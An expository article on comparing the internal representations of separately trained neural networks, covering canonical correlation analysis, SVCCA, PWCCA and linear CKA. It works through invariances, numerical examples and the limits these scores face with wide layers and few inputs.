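# Comparing independently trained neural networks with canonical correlation and distance correlation

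## What could it mean for two separately trained networks to share structure?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers made of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and usually passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the training data. Training runs with different random starts end with different weights, yet the networks often perform almost equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs from different random starts, and their accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. This raises the question of whether the networks also came to resemble each other internally.

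To compare two networks statistically, researchers show both the same inputs, record their internal activity, and measure how closely the two records are related. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of units in one network that rise and fall together with weighted sums of units in the other. Distance correlation compares the distances between the inputs' activity patterns in one network with the corresponding distances in the other. Both methods give numbers between 0 and 1. A high number is hard to interpret because "shared structure" can refer to at least four different claims.

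### Representations and paired rows

A network's representation of an input at a chosen layer is the vector of that layer's activations. For example, a layer of 500 units represents each photograph as 500 numbers. Stacking these vectors gives an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. X denotes the n-by-p activation matrix of one model (n inputs, p units), and Y denotes the n-by-q activation matrix of the other. The two layers may differ in width, and the models may differ in design.

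Row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input. The same requirement applied when *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) introduced CCA, with the example of comparing people's mental test scores with their physical measurements. If each person's scores were paired with a stranger's measurements, the relation between the tables would be lost, even though the averages and spreads within each table would stay the same.

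Networks can match closely on such unpaired summaries. Li and colleagues found that average activation varied considerably between units within a network, but the distribution of those averages was almost identical across networks. Similar distributions don't show whether the networks respond alike to any particular photograph.

### Why units cannot be matched by position

The columns can differ even between networks that have the same outputs. Network A in the table below has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, which sit between input and output. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the second computes x₂ − x₁. Each then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is twice the first activation plus five times the second. The other three networks in the table have different hidden activations but the same outputs as network A.

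| Network | Activations for input (4, 1) | Activations for input (1, 4) | Outgoing weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 5 | 6, 15 |
| B: units swapped | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 5, 2 | 6, 15 |
| C: first unit times ten | 30, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.2, 5 | 6, 15 |
| D: units mixed | 3, 3 | 3, −3 | 3.5, −1.5 | 6, 15 |

Network B has the hidden units of A in reverse order, along with their weights. The output is a sum over hidden units, so their order does not affect it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out the identity for a layer of any width. Although A and B compute the same function, their first units have a correlation of −1 over these two inputs, so a column-by-column comparison would make the networks look like opposites. Network C uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten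 also multiplies its activation by ten, so dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the output unchanged.

In network D, the first activation is the sum of A's two activations and the second is their difference. The outgoing weights 3.5 and −1.5 undo this mixture. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that multiplying the activations X by any invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights W by the inverse M⁻¹, leaves the product XW unchanged.

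The next layer can always undo M, but the layer before it cannot always produce M's output, since a ReLU unit cannot have a negative activation such as −3. Network D therefore needs linear hidden units, or an extra linear step after the ReLU. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. For activation functions that act on each unit separately, it lists reorderings of the units, plus positive rescaling for ReLU or sign flips for tanh. Arbitrary invertible mixtures are possible where one linear map feeds directly into another. One example is the query and key weights in a transformer, the design behind current language models. The products of these weights determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another.

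### Three classes of invariance

Since the columns are partly arbitrary, a useful score has to ignore some changes to them. A change to a representation that doesn't affect a score is called an invariance of that score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a measure can tell two representations apart only if they differ by more than the changes it ignores. Three classes of change matter most, each broader than the one before.

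Under the narrowest definition, two representations are the same if their points form the same shape, regardless of rotation, reflection or overall size. Treating the rows of X as n points, this means X can become cXQ, where c is a positive number and Q is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles). Reordering the units is a special case. These changes multiply all distances between inputs by c.

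The second class allows any invertible linear map, so X becomes XM. Such a map can also stretch the cloud of points along one direction or shear it. Hotelling gave the example of recording a person's height to the shoulder along with either the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head or the person's full height. Either pair can be computed from the other by addition or subtraction, so a relation between body and mind should not depend on which pair the investigator recorded. An invertible linear map preserves the set of quantities that can be computed as weighted sums of the columns, and two representations count as the same when they share this set.

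The third class contains all invertible maps, including nonlinear ones, so two representations count as the same whenever each determines the other. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, doesn't change under these maps. Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing representations. If every layer of a network is invertible, every layer retains all the information in the input, so the mutual information between any two layers is equal, no matter how much the network rearranges its inputs.

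Four inputs at the corners of a square show the difference between the first two classes. Stretching the square tenfold along one side makes a thin rectangle, where each corner has one nearest neighbour instead of two. An invertible linear map can turn the square into this rectangle, but rotation and uniform scaling cannot. Points on a straight line and the same points placed along an open arc are equivalent only under the third class.

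Researchers disagree about which class suits neural networks. Network D supports the second, since a mixture that the next layer can undo hardly seems a real difference. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation would have changed the learning, while rotating it would not, given the usual random initial weights. They also found that networks with different random starts develop similar leading principal components (the directions of greatest variation), which suggests that scale holds information worth keeping.

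They also raise a practical objection that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can generally carry the layer's n points, one per input, to any other arrangement of n linearly independent points, so a score that such maps leave unchanged can't distinguish one representation from another. This second objection applies to everyone who uses CCA. The first is weaker for a frozen model, a trained model whose weights stay fixed during the comparison, if the question is only what a later layer could extract from it.

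### Where the methods came from

Hotelling designed his method to find the relations between two sets of variables that do not change under linear transformations within each set. He called the resulting pairs of weighted sums canonical variates and their correlations canonical correlations. His examples were winds, crop prices and marksmen firing side by side.

The comparison of networks began with a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a mental state lies in its position in a space of neural activation. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two such spaces with different dimensions were the same. In response, Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, computed the distance between every pair of inputs inside each network and correlated the two lists of distances. This method does not require matching dimensions,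 and its result does not change when either space is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled.

They tried it on small networks that sorted light readings from 627 colour samples into five colour categories. The correlations all exceeded 0.87 among networks that received the readings in the same format, and 0.8 across three different input formats. Inputs in those three formats were themselves correlated, at about 0.6 or higher, so part of the similarity between networks may have come from the data. Inputs in a fourth format were almost unrelated to the others, and networks trained on them correlated somewhat less with the rest.

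Neuroscientists had the same difficulty comparing brains with computer models, because no rule matches a unit in a model to a channel in a recording. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed this correspondence problem with a technique of the same name, which also compares similarities between pairs of stimuli. In 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, by Barrett, Morcos and Macke, presented the technique alongside CCA as a tool shared by neuroscience and machine learning.

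Li and colleagues first tested the narrowest possibility, that two networks contain the same units in a different order. They matched each unit in one network to the unit in the other with the highest correlation. That correlation did not exceed 0.5 for 17% of units in the first layer and 92% in the fourth. They then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network, and in the first layer an average of 4.7 units gave a reasonable prediction. They concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual directions that span them. For example, one network might cover a space of face features with six units and another with five. The evidence for this is good in the first two layers, but in deeper layers the predictions were poor, for reasons they could not explain.

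### Four claims under one name

These studies did not all test the same thing. Someone who reports that two networks share structure may mean any of the following:

1. The representations are statistically dependent.
2. The representations contain the same linear subspace.
3. The representations arrange inputs in the same geometry.
4. The models use the same information in the same way.

Claim 1 means only that knowing one model's representation of an input changes what one should expect of the other's. This is much weaker than equivalence under the third class of invariance, which requires each representation to determine the other completely. It is also easy to satisfy, because both models receive the same input. If both encode the overall brightness of a photograph, their representations are dependent even if they have nothing else in common.

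Under claim 2, some weighted sums of the columns of X match weighted sums of the columns of Y. The match can be partial, covering perhaps ten directions out of five hundred. Dependence between the networks does not guarantee such a match. For example, one unit might measure how far brightness is above or below average, as a positive or negative number, while a unit in the other network measures only the size of that difference. The second unit depends entirely on the first, but their correlation is zero if bright and dark differences of each size are equally common.

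Claim 3 is about distances. If two representations agree exactly in all distances, up to a common factor, they also span the same subspace. The converse is false, since the square and the rectangle span the same subspace but differ in geometry. But with real data, Euclidean distances depend mainly on the few directions of greatest variation, so two models may agree well in geometry and still differ in most of the directions with less variation.

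Claim 4 is a different kind of claim because X and Y contain no information about what the later layers do. If we change network A's outgoing weights from 2 and 5 to 2 and 0, the hidden activations stay the same for every input, so any measure of similarity gives a perfect score. But the altered network ignores its second hidden unit and outputs 0 for the input (1, 4), where A outputs 15. Conversely, Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations.

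### Why interpretability researchers care

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of particular networks by their internal parts, which is slow work. An explanation found in one model carries over to another only if the two have something in common, and the four claims differ in how much would carry over if each were true.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two forms of the hypothesis that models converge. In the weak form, models learn the same algorithms, possibly with different representations. In the strong form, the representations themselves converge. Claims 2 and 3 belong with the strong form, and claim 4 is closer to the weak form. They say the weak form is supported by attention patterns and circuits that recur across models, while the evidence for the strong form is mostly similarity scores that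 recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

Researchers have not settled what counts as the same mechanism in two networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two models might correspond: function, position, the stage of training at which they appear, relations to other parts, and place in the space of weights or activations. He tested two of these on attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. In small language models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word) appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied much more. Trott measured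 where the heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient evidence of what they do.

A shared subspace may be enough for some practical purposes. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of 110 pairs of language models, using only unlabelled prompts. They used these maps to transfer tools built for one model to another, including a direction in activation space that governs whether the model refuses a request. How much transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map, so a correspondence found on one kind of text may not hold for another.

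## How does canonical correlation analysis compare two representations?

Canonical correlation analysis measures how far two representations contain the same linear subspace, by matching weighted sums of units across the two models.

Canonical correlation analysis can find a stronger correlation than comparing units one at a time. Suppose one model has a single unit whose activations on four inputs, after subtracting their average, are (1, 1, −1, −1). The other model has two units, with activations (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). Each of these has a correlation of 0.71 with the first model's unit. But weighting the two units equally and adding them gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a correlation of 1 with that unit.

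### Finding the pairs

Canonical correlation analysis first centres each column of X and Y by subtracting the column's average over the n inputs. Correlations don't depend on constant offsets, so centring doesn't change them. Each centred column is a vector with n entries. Its squared length is proportional to the unit's variance, and the correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between them.

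CCA then looks for a weight vector a, with one weight per unit of X, and a weight vector b, with one weight per unit of Y. The products Xa and Yb are the canonical variates, and each has one number per input. Their correlation is

ρ = (Xa)ᵀ(Yb) / (‖Xa‖ ‖Yb‖)

The numerator is the sum over inputs of one variate times the other, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Doubling *a* doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so we can fix the two lengths at 1 and maximise the numerator alone. The largest value is the first canonical correlation. It is never negative, because changing the sign of *a* changes the sign of the correlation.

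The second pair maximises the same quantity, but Xa₂ must be uncorrelated with Xa₁, and Yb₂ with Yb₁. Without this condition, the search would return the first pair again. Each later pair must likewise be uncorrelated with all earlier ones. If the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, this gives as many pairs as the narrower layer has units. Variates from different pairs are also uncorrelated across the two models, so Xa₁ has no correlation with Yb₂. The linear relationship between two layers therefore reduces to separate pairs with one correlation each.

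Hotelling solved the problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of maximising a quantity under constraints. Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, go through the steps. At the maximum, the weights satisfy two equations:

XᵀYb = ρXᵀXa and YᵀXa = ρYᵀYb

Solving the first equation for a and substituting the result into the second leaves an eigenvalue problem, whose eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations.

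Orthonormal bases give a shorter route. Let Qx be a matrix whose columns have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and span the same subspace as the columns of X. A standard algorithm, the QR decomposition, writes X as QxRx, where Rx is an invertible matrix. Qy and Ry do the same for Y. Any weighted sum Xa is then also a weighted sum Qxc, with c = Rxa, and the length of Xa equals the length of c. The problem becomes:

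maximise cᵀ(QxᵀQy)d over all vectors c and d of length 1

The first canonical correlation is the largest singular value of the matrix QxᵀQy. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), and the singular values are the stretch factors. The remaining singular values, in decreasing order, are the later canonical correlations, because their vectors are perpendicular to the earlier ones. Multiplying c by the inverse of Rx recovers the weights a.

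In the four-input case, Qx is the first model's column divided by its length, 2. Qy contains the second model's columns, each divided by √2. QxᵀQy is then the single row (0.71, 0.71), whose only singular value is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

### Canonical correlations as angles

The columns of X span a subspace of n-dimensional space that consists of all weighted sums of that layer's units. The columns of Y span another. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, proved that the singular values of QxᵀQy are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction and gives a canonical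 correlation of 1, while an angle of 90° gives a correlation of 0.

For example, two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space cross along a line. The first angle between them is 0° because both planes contain that line, and the second is the tilt of one plane relative to the other. Planes that cross at right angles have canonical correlations of 1 and 0.

In a numerical example, Uurtio and colleagues drew 60 observations of four random variables, then built a second set of three variables by adding a little noise to three of the first four and reversing the sign of one. The canonical correlations were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92. The reversed sign did not matter because a negative weight undoes it, and the variable without a counterpart received weights close to zero. When they applied the same weights to 40 new observations, all three correlations were 0.98. These are held-out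 scores, since the new observations were not used to choose the weights.

The angles can be hard to compute accurately. The older method starts from XᵀX and YᵀY, and it loses precision when some columns are almost weighted sums of others. Björck and Golub avoided this by working from the orthonormal bases. But they also found in their error analysis that small changes in the data can shift the angles considerably when X or Y has a large condition number, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. A layer whose variance lies mostly in a few directions has a large condition number.

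The weights are less certain than the correlations. Björck and Golub note that the directions, unlike the angles, are not always unique. If two canonical correlations are equal, any rotation of the two directions fits equally well. Limited data also makes the weights uncertain. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, studied random data in which the two sets of variables share a single correlated direction. When the numbers of variables grow in proportion to the number of observations, the estimated variates stay at a fixed angle from the true ones. The error shrinks only as the number of observations per variable rises. A researcher who wants to interpret the shared direction, for example to say that both networks encode brightness, therefore needs many more inputs than units.

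### Reducing the list to one number

Two layers of 500 units have 500 canonical correlations, which researchers usually summarize with one number. The common choices are the first correlation, the mean, and the mean of the squares. Both means divide by the number of units in the narrower layer. The table gives all three summaries for some invented cases, assuming enough data to know the correlations exactly.

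| Case | Canonical correlations | First | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 500 units with ten directions in common | ten 1s, 490 zeros | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The same layers cut to 20 directions each, including the common ten | ten 1s, ten zeros | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A layer of 10 units that lies wholly inside a layer of 500 | ten 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two layers of 2 units with a partial match in both directions | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

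The first correlation measures only how good the best match is. It equals 1 when the models share one direction, such as overall brightness, even if the other 499 are unrelated.

The mean depends on how many directions the researcher counts. In the first two rows of the table, the networks share the same ten directions, but the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.5 when the researcher discards 480 unmatched directions from each network. In the third row, the mean is 1 even though 490 directions of the wider layer have no counterpart. Two means are therefore hard to compare unless the layers have the same width and the researcher treated them the same way.

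The mean square of the correlations has a clearer interpretation than their mean. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the share of variance that a linear regression on Y explains in Qx, the version of X in which every direction has the same variance. It also distinguishes a perfect match and a failure, with correlations of 1 and 0, from two weak matches with correlations of 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the mean square is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Like the mean, the mean square depends on the number of directions.

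Hotelling proposed another summary, the vector correlation, which is the product of all the canonical correlations when the two sets are the same size. It is the opposite extreme from the first canonical correlation, because a single unmatched direction makes it zero.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that the mean canonical correlation usually makes networks look less similar than they are, because it counts directions that the networks do not need. They compared layers at different points in training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. Directions that stabilised early mostly stayed stable, while the others kept drifting, so they interpret the drifting directions as noise. The evidence is indirect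 because a later layer could use a drifting direction and adjust its weights as the direction moves.

### A perfect correlation in one percent of the variance

All of these summaries also ignore how much of each representation the matching directions account for. Let s, u and v be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. One model has two units with activations s and 10u, and the other has two units with activations 10v and s:

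X = (s, 10u), Y = (10v, s)

The models have s in common and nothing else. The units of X have variances 1 and 100 and are uncorrelated, and those of Y have variances 100 and 1. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation gives an orthonormal basis for each model (apart from a constant factor), namely (s, u) and (v, s). The matrix of correlations between these bases plays the part of QxᵀQy:

| | v | s |
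|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 0 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0. The first canonical correlation is 1, the mean and the mean square are both 0.5, and Hotelling's product is 0. In each model, the common direction accounts for 1 of the total variance of 101, or about 1%.

The mean is 0.5 because one direction in two matches and the mean counts every direction equally, regardless of how much variance it carries. The mean can therefore be far from the fraction of variance that matches. Here, a linear regression that predicts the original X from Y explains only 1/101 of X's variance, because it recovers s and nothing of 10u.

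Exchanging the scales gives X = (10s, u) and Y = (v, 10s). The common direction then holds about 99% of the variance in each model, but the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0, so no summary of them can distinguish this pair of models from the first.

### Should a score ignore invertible linear maps?

The two pairs get the same score because an invertible linear map connects them. Multiplying X by an invertible matrix M changes the columns but not the subspace they span, so the same Qx works for both X and XM, and every canonical correlation stays the same. Adding a constant to a unit's activation doesn't change the correlations either, because centring removes the constant.

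Hotelling found that, conversely, any quantity that depends only on the correlations among the variables and is unchanged by invertible linear maps within each set is a function of the canonical correlations. If researchers want this invariance and work from correlations, their only choice is therefore how to summarise the canonical correlations.

The argument for the invariance is that the next layer can undo such a map, as network D illustrated. Here, a next layer that needs s can recover it from either pair of models by adjusting one weight.

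Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested similarity measures on pairs of networks known to compute the same function. He rescaled individual units in pretrained image classifiers and compensated elsewhere to keep the outputs unchanged, much as in network C of the earlier table. None of the eight measures that returned a value scored the pairs as exactly equivalent. Plain CCA would, because rescaling units leaves every canonical correlation at 1. This is a fair test of whether a measure responds to changes that don't affect the network's function, but Armenta chose the rescalings himself, and training might never produce such pairs.

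The invariance also helps researchers distinguish a loss of information from a change in how the network encodes it. *SEIS* (2026) compares a network's representations of original and transformed inputs. It uses the mean canonical correlation to measure whether information is preserved up to a linear change of basis, and a separate score to measure whether the features also stay aligned. Geometric transformations of the input lowered the alignment score but left the mean canonical correlation high.

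Kornblith and colleagues object to ignoring scale because scale affects training and is partly consistent across networks. They add that ignoring it gives the same score to networks that match only in their largest components and to networks that match only in their smallest, as with the two pairs of models above.

Kornblith and colleagues found an example of consistent scale in ten transformers trained from different random starts to translate English into German. These networks alternate between two kinds of sublayer, one that moves information between positions in the text and one that processes each position separately. Before each sublayer, the network multiplies every unit by a learned number. CCA ignores the scale of individual units, so it gives identical scores before and after this multiplication. Kornblith and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares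 the two models' tables of similarities between inputs. After the multiplication, CKA showed an alternating pattern across the sublayers that was consistent between networks, so the learned scales contained a regularity that CCA could not detect.

The mean square canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between every principal component of X and every principal component of Y with equal weight, while linear CKA weights each overlap by the variances of both components. For X = (s, 10u) and Y = (10v, s), the mean square canonical correlation is 0.5, but linear CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. If s is multiplied by 10 instead of u and v, linear CKA rises to 0.9999.

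The right measure of similarity between the two models depends on the question. CCA is better for comparing what a later layer could read out with suitable weights, while CKA is better for checking whether the most prominent variation in one model is also prominent in the other.

### When the layer is as wide as the data set

The practical objection that this invariance is a problem for very wide layers rests on a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. The theorem applies to any score that compares two representations and doesn't change when an invertible linear map is applied to the first. If X and Y have the same width and each has n linearly independent rows, one per input, then X and Y get exactly the same score when compared with a third representation Z.

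The proof constructs an invertible matrix M such that XM = Y. If the layers have exactly n units, X and Y are square and invertible, so M = X⁻¹Y works. If they have more than n units, we can add rows to X and Y, perpendicular to each matrix's existing rows, until both are square and invertible. The same formula, applied to the extended matrices, then gives M. Multiplying X by M doesn't change its score, so X and Y have the same score.

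For example, Network A from the earlier table has two units, and its activations for two inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 3). Suppose an unrelated network has activations (1, 2) and (5, 1) for the same inputs. Multiplying A's table on the right by the matrix with rows (1/3, 2/3) and (5/3, 1/3) gives the other network's table. Such a matrix exists for any other two-unit network whose two rows are linearly independent, including an untrained one.

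A score with this invariance can depend only on the subspace that a layer's columns span. If a layer has n independent columns, that subspace is the whole n-dimensional space, which is the same for every such layer. Centring lowers the threshold to n − 1 independent columns, because the entries of a centred column must sum to zero. If either layer's centred columns span all n − 1 dimensions, their subspace contains the other layer's, and every canonical correlation is 1.

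Some correlations are forced to 1 even earlier, once p + q exceeds n − 1. Subspaces of dimensions p and q must then overlap, just as two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space must share a line. With 800 inputs and two layers of 500 independent units each, at least 500 + 500 − 799 = 201 canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the networks have learned. Even with enough inputs to avoid this forced overlap, chance raises the correlations between unrelated representations.

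These limits matter most for convolutional networks, which apply each filter at every position in an image. A layer with 96 filters applied to a 32-by-32 image has 98,304 activations, while CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a similarity measure could need more examples than the network needed for training. The problem is usually easier to avoid for language models, since each token can supply a row and text is plentiful.

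Researchers who cannot add inputs can reduce the number of columns. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image, which leaves one column per filter but discards information about where the filter responded. Another option is to keep only the leading principal components of each representation. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) warns that the numbers of components kept on the two sides should not add up to more than the number of samples. In its simulations, keeping five components on each side worked best. Keeping more made the estimated correlations too high, and keeping fewer made them too low because the discarded components contained part of what the two data sets had in common.

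### Regularised CCA

Regularised CCA keeps all the columns but penalises directions with little variance. The original version, the canonical ridge, adds a positive constant κ to each diagonal entry of the two covariance matrices before computing the weights, which raises the variance of every direction by κ. Both matrices are then invertible even when there are more units than inputs, and a direction whose variance is small compared with κ can no longer produce a high value.

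In the example X = (s, 10u), Y = (10v, s), the first value falls from 1 to 1/(1 + κ), which is 0.09 when κ is 10. If the common direction had a variance of 100 in both models, the same penalty would give 100/110, or 0.91. The two variates still match perfectly in both cases, so these values are no longer correlations. They depend on both the strength of the match and the variance of the common direction in each model.

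The user has to choose κ, and Uurtio and colleagues describe how to do this by cross-validation. The user fits the weights on part of the data with several values of κ, then keeps the value that gives the highest correlation on the rest. In a simulation with 60 observations, 70 variables in one set and 10 in the other, they penalised only the larger set, and the best κ was 0.09.

Kornblith and colleagues doubt that this helps when the goal is to measure similarity. They show that, with suitable normalisation, the canonical ridge ranges from the mean square canonical correlation at κ = 0 to linear CKA as κ grows without limit. The constant therefore determines how much weight variance gets, which is where the two measures differ. Cross-validation picks the value that makes the fitted weights predict best on new inputs, which need not give the most meaningful measure of similarity. The chosen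 value can also change with the number of inputs, so two studies of the same pair of networks could use different measures.

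## What do SVCCA and PWCCA change, and can they match layers across networks?

The mean canonical correlation counts every direction equally, so weak directions that are mostly noise can lower the score of two networks that agree on everything important. Two variants of CCA try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the weak directions before running CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps them but usually gives them less weight in the average.

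### SVCCA: discarding the weak directions

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, in *SVCCA* (2017), were the first to use CCA to compare deep networks. Their method has three steps:

1. Write each centred activation matrix as a singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, and the squared singular values in S are proportional to the variances along them.
2. Keep the smallest number of leading components that together explain at least 99% of the variance. This leaves X′ with k columns and Y′ with m columns.
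3. Run CCA on X′ and Y′ and average the canonical correlations:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ) / r, where r is the smaller of k and m

In the earlier example, X = (s, 10u) and Y = (10v, s), the models share only s. The component 10u holds 99.01% of the variance in X, which just passes the threshold, so SVCCA discards s from X. It discards s from Y for the same reason. The remaining components, u and v, are unrelated, so the SVCCA score is 0, while the plain mean is 0.5.

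This result is sensitive to both the threshold and its definition. A threshold of 99.1% would keep both directions and bring the score back to 0.5. *SVCCA* refers to variance in its main text, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. By that formula the leading component accounts for 10/11, or 91%, so a 99% threshold keeps both directions and the score is again 0.5. Two researchers who report "SVCCA at 99%" could therefore get 0 and 0.5 from the same data.

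Raghu and colleagues justify the first two steps with three hypothetical layers. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C each have 200, including all 50 of A's, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. Plain CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. If the noise is weak, SVCCA cuts B to about 50 directions and leaves C with 200, so the number of retained directions distinguishes the two cases. The average correlation is 1 in both cases because the sum is divided by the size of the smaller layer. The number of retained directions is therefore worth reporting along with the score.

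SVCCA is also less invariant than CCA. Kornblith and colleagues note that an invertible linear map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit. The SVCCA score between a layer and its rescaled version was slightly below 1, because rescaling changes which directions make up 99% of the variance.

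### PWCCA: weighting the average

Morcos and colleagues proposed PWCCA on the assumption that a canonical variate matters more if it accounts for more of the layer's original activations. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variate of X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. The weight of the i-th correlation adds up the absolute inner products of hᵢ with every unit:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

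PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

In the example, the canonical variates of X are s and u, with correlations 1 and 0. Up to a common factor, s has an inner product of 1 with the first unit and 0 with the second, so its weight is 1. The weight of u is 10, so PWCCA is (1 × 1 + 10 × 0)/11 = 1/11, or about 0.09.

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two models, so the score can depend on which model is used. Suppose the shared direction s is strong in one model and weak in the other, as in X = (10s, u) and Y = (10v, s). Weighted by X, PWCCA is 10/11. Weighted by Y, it is 1/11. Researchers often average the two scores, which here gives 0.5 and no longer shows how much they differ.

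PWCCA also changes when X is rotated, because the formula adds absolute values unit by unit. A direction spread evenly over 100 units gets ten times the weight of an equally strong direction that lies in a single unit.

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA's weighting on artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 data points. They varied the number of dimensions with a shared signal from 20 to 199 and filled the rest with independent noise. As the share of signal fell, the unweighted mean correlation fell too, PWCCA hardly changed, and SVCCA came in between. But the noise was weaker than the signal, which weighting by size requires to work. They defend making the noise weaker with evidence that networks lose little accuracy when their smallest weights are removed. A network could still rely on a weak direction, and PWCCA would then understate what the networks share.

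### Linear CKA, and why the scores differ

In linear CKA, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their representations, so the tables of similarities for centred X and Y are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of both tables. The same number follows from the much smaller matrices of products between units:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

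Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another similarity function, such as the RBF kernel, which decreases as the distance between two inputs grows. For one family of such functions, the numerator is equivalent to distance covariance, the quantity that distance correlation normalizes.

In the example, we divide each matrix product by the number of inputs. YᵀX then has a single nonzero entry, the 1 from s. XᵀX has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √10,001. YᵀY has the same norm, so linear CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The next table compares the scores. Its last column swaps the scales so that the shared direction is the strong one.

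| Score | Weight of shared to unshared direction in the first pair | X = (s, 10u), Y = (10v, s) | X = (10s, u), Y = (v, 10s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 1 to 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The four scores differ in how much the size of a direction counts. The unshared direction has ten times the standard deviation of the shared one. The plain mean weights the two directions equally, while PWCCA gives the unshared direction 10 times the weight. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and correlations in PWCCA gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. Regression therefore gives the unshared direction 100 times the weight, and the explained share here is 1/101. Linear CKA multiplies the variances from both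 models, which raises the ratio to 10,000. SVCCA uses a cutoff instead of a gradual weighting.

Linear CKA can therefore be near 1 when two models agree only in a few dominant directions, and low when they disagree only in those directions.

### Early findings with SVCCA and PWCCA

Raghu and colleagues first used SVCCA to follow single networks through training. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network (which adds the input of each block of layers to its output) on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final representations first, with some exceptions at the very top. They therefore proposed Freeze Training, which saves computation by stopping updates to the lower layers one after another while the higher layers continue to learn. Over ten runs, this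 also appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

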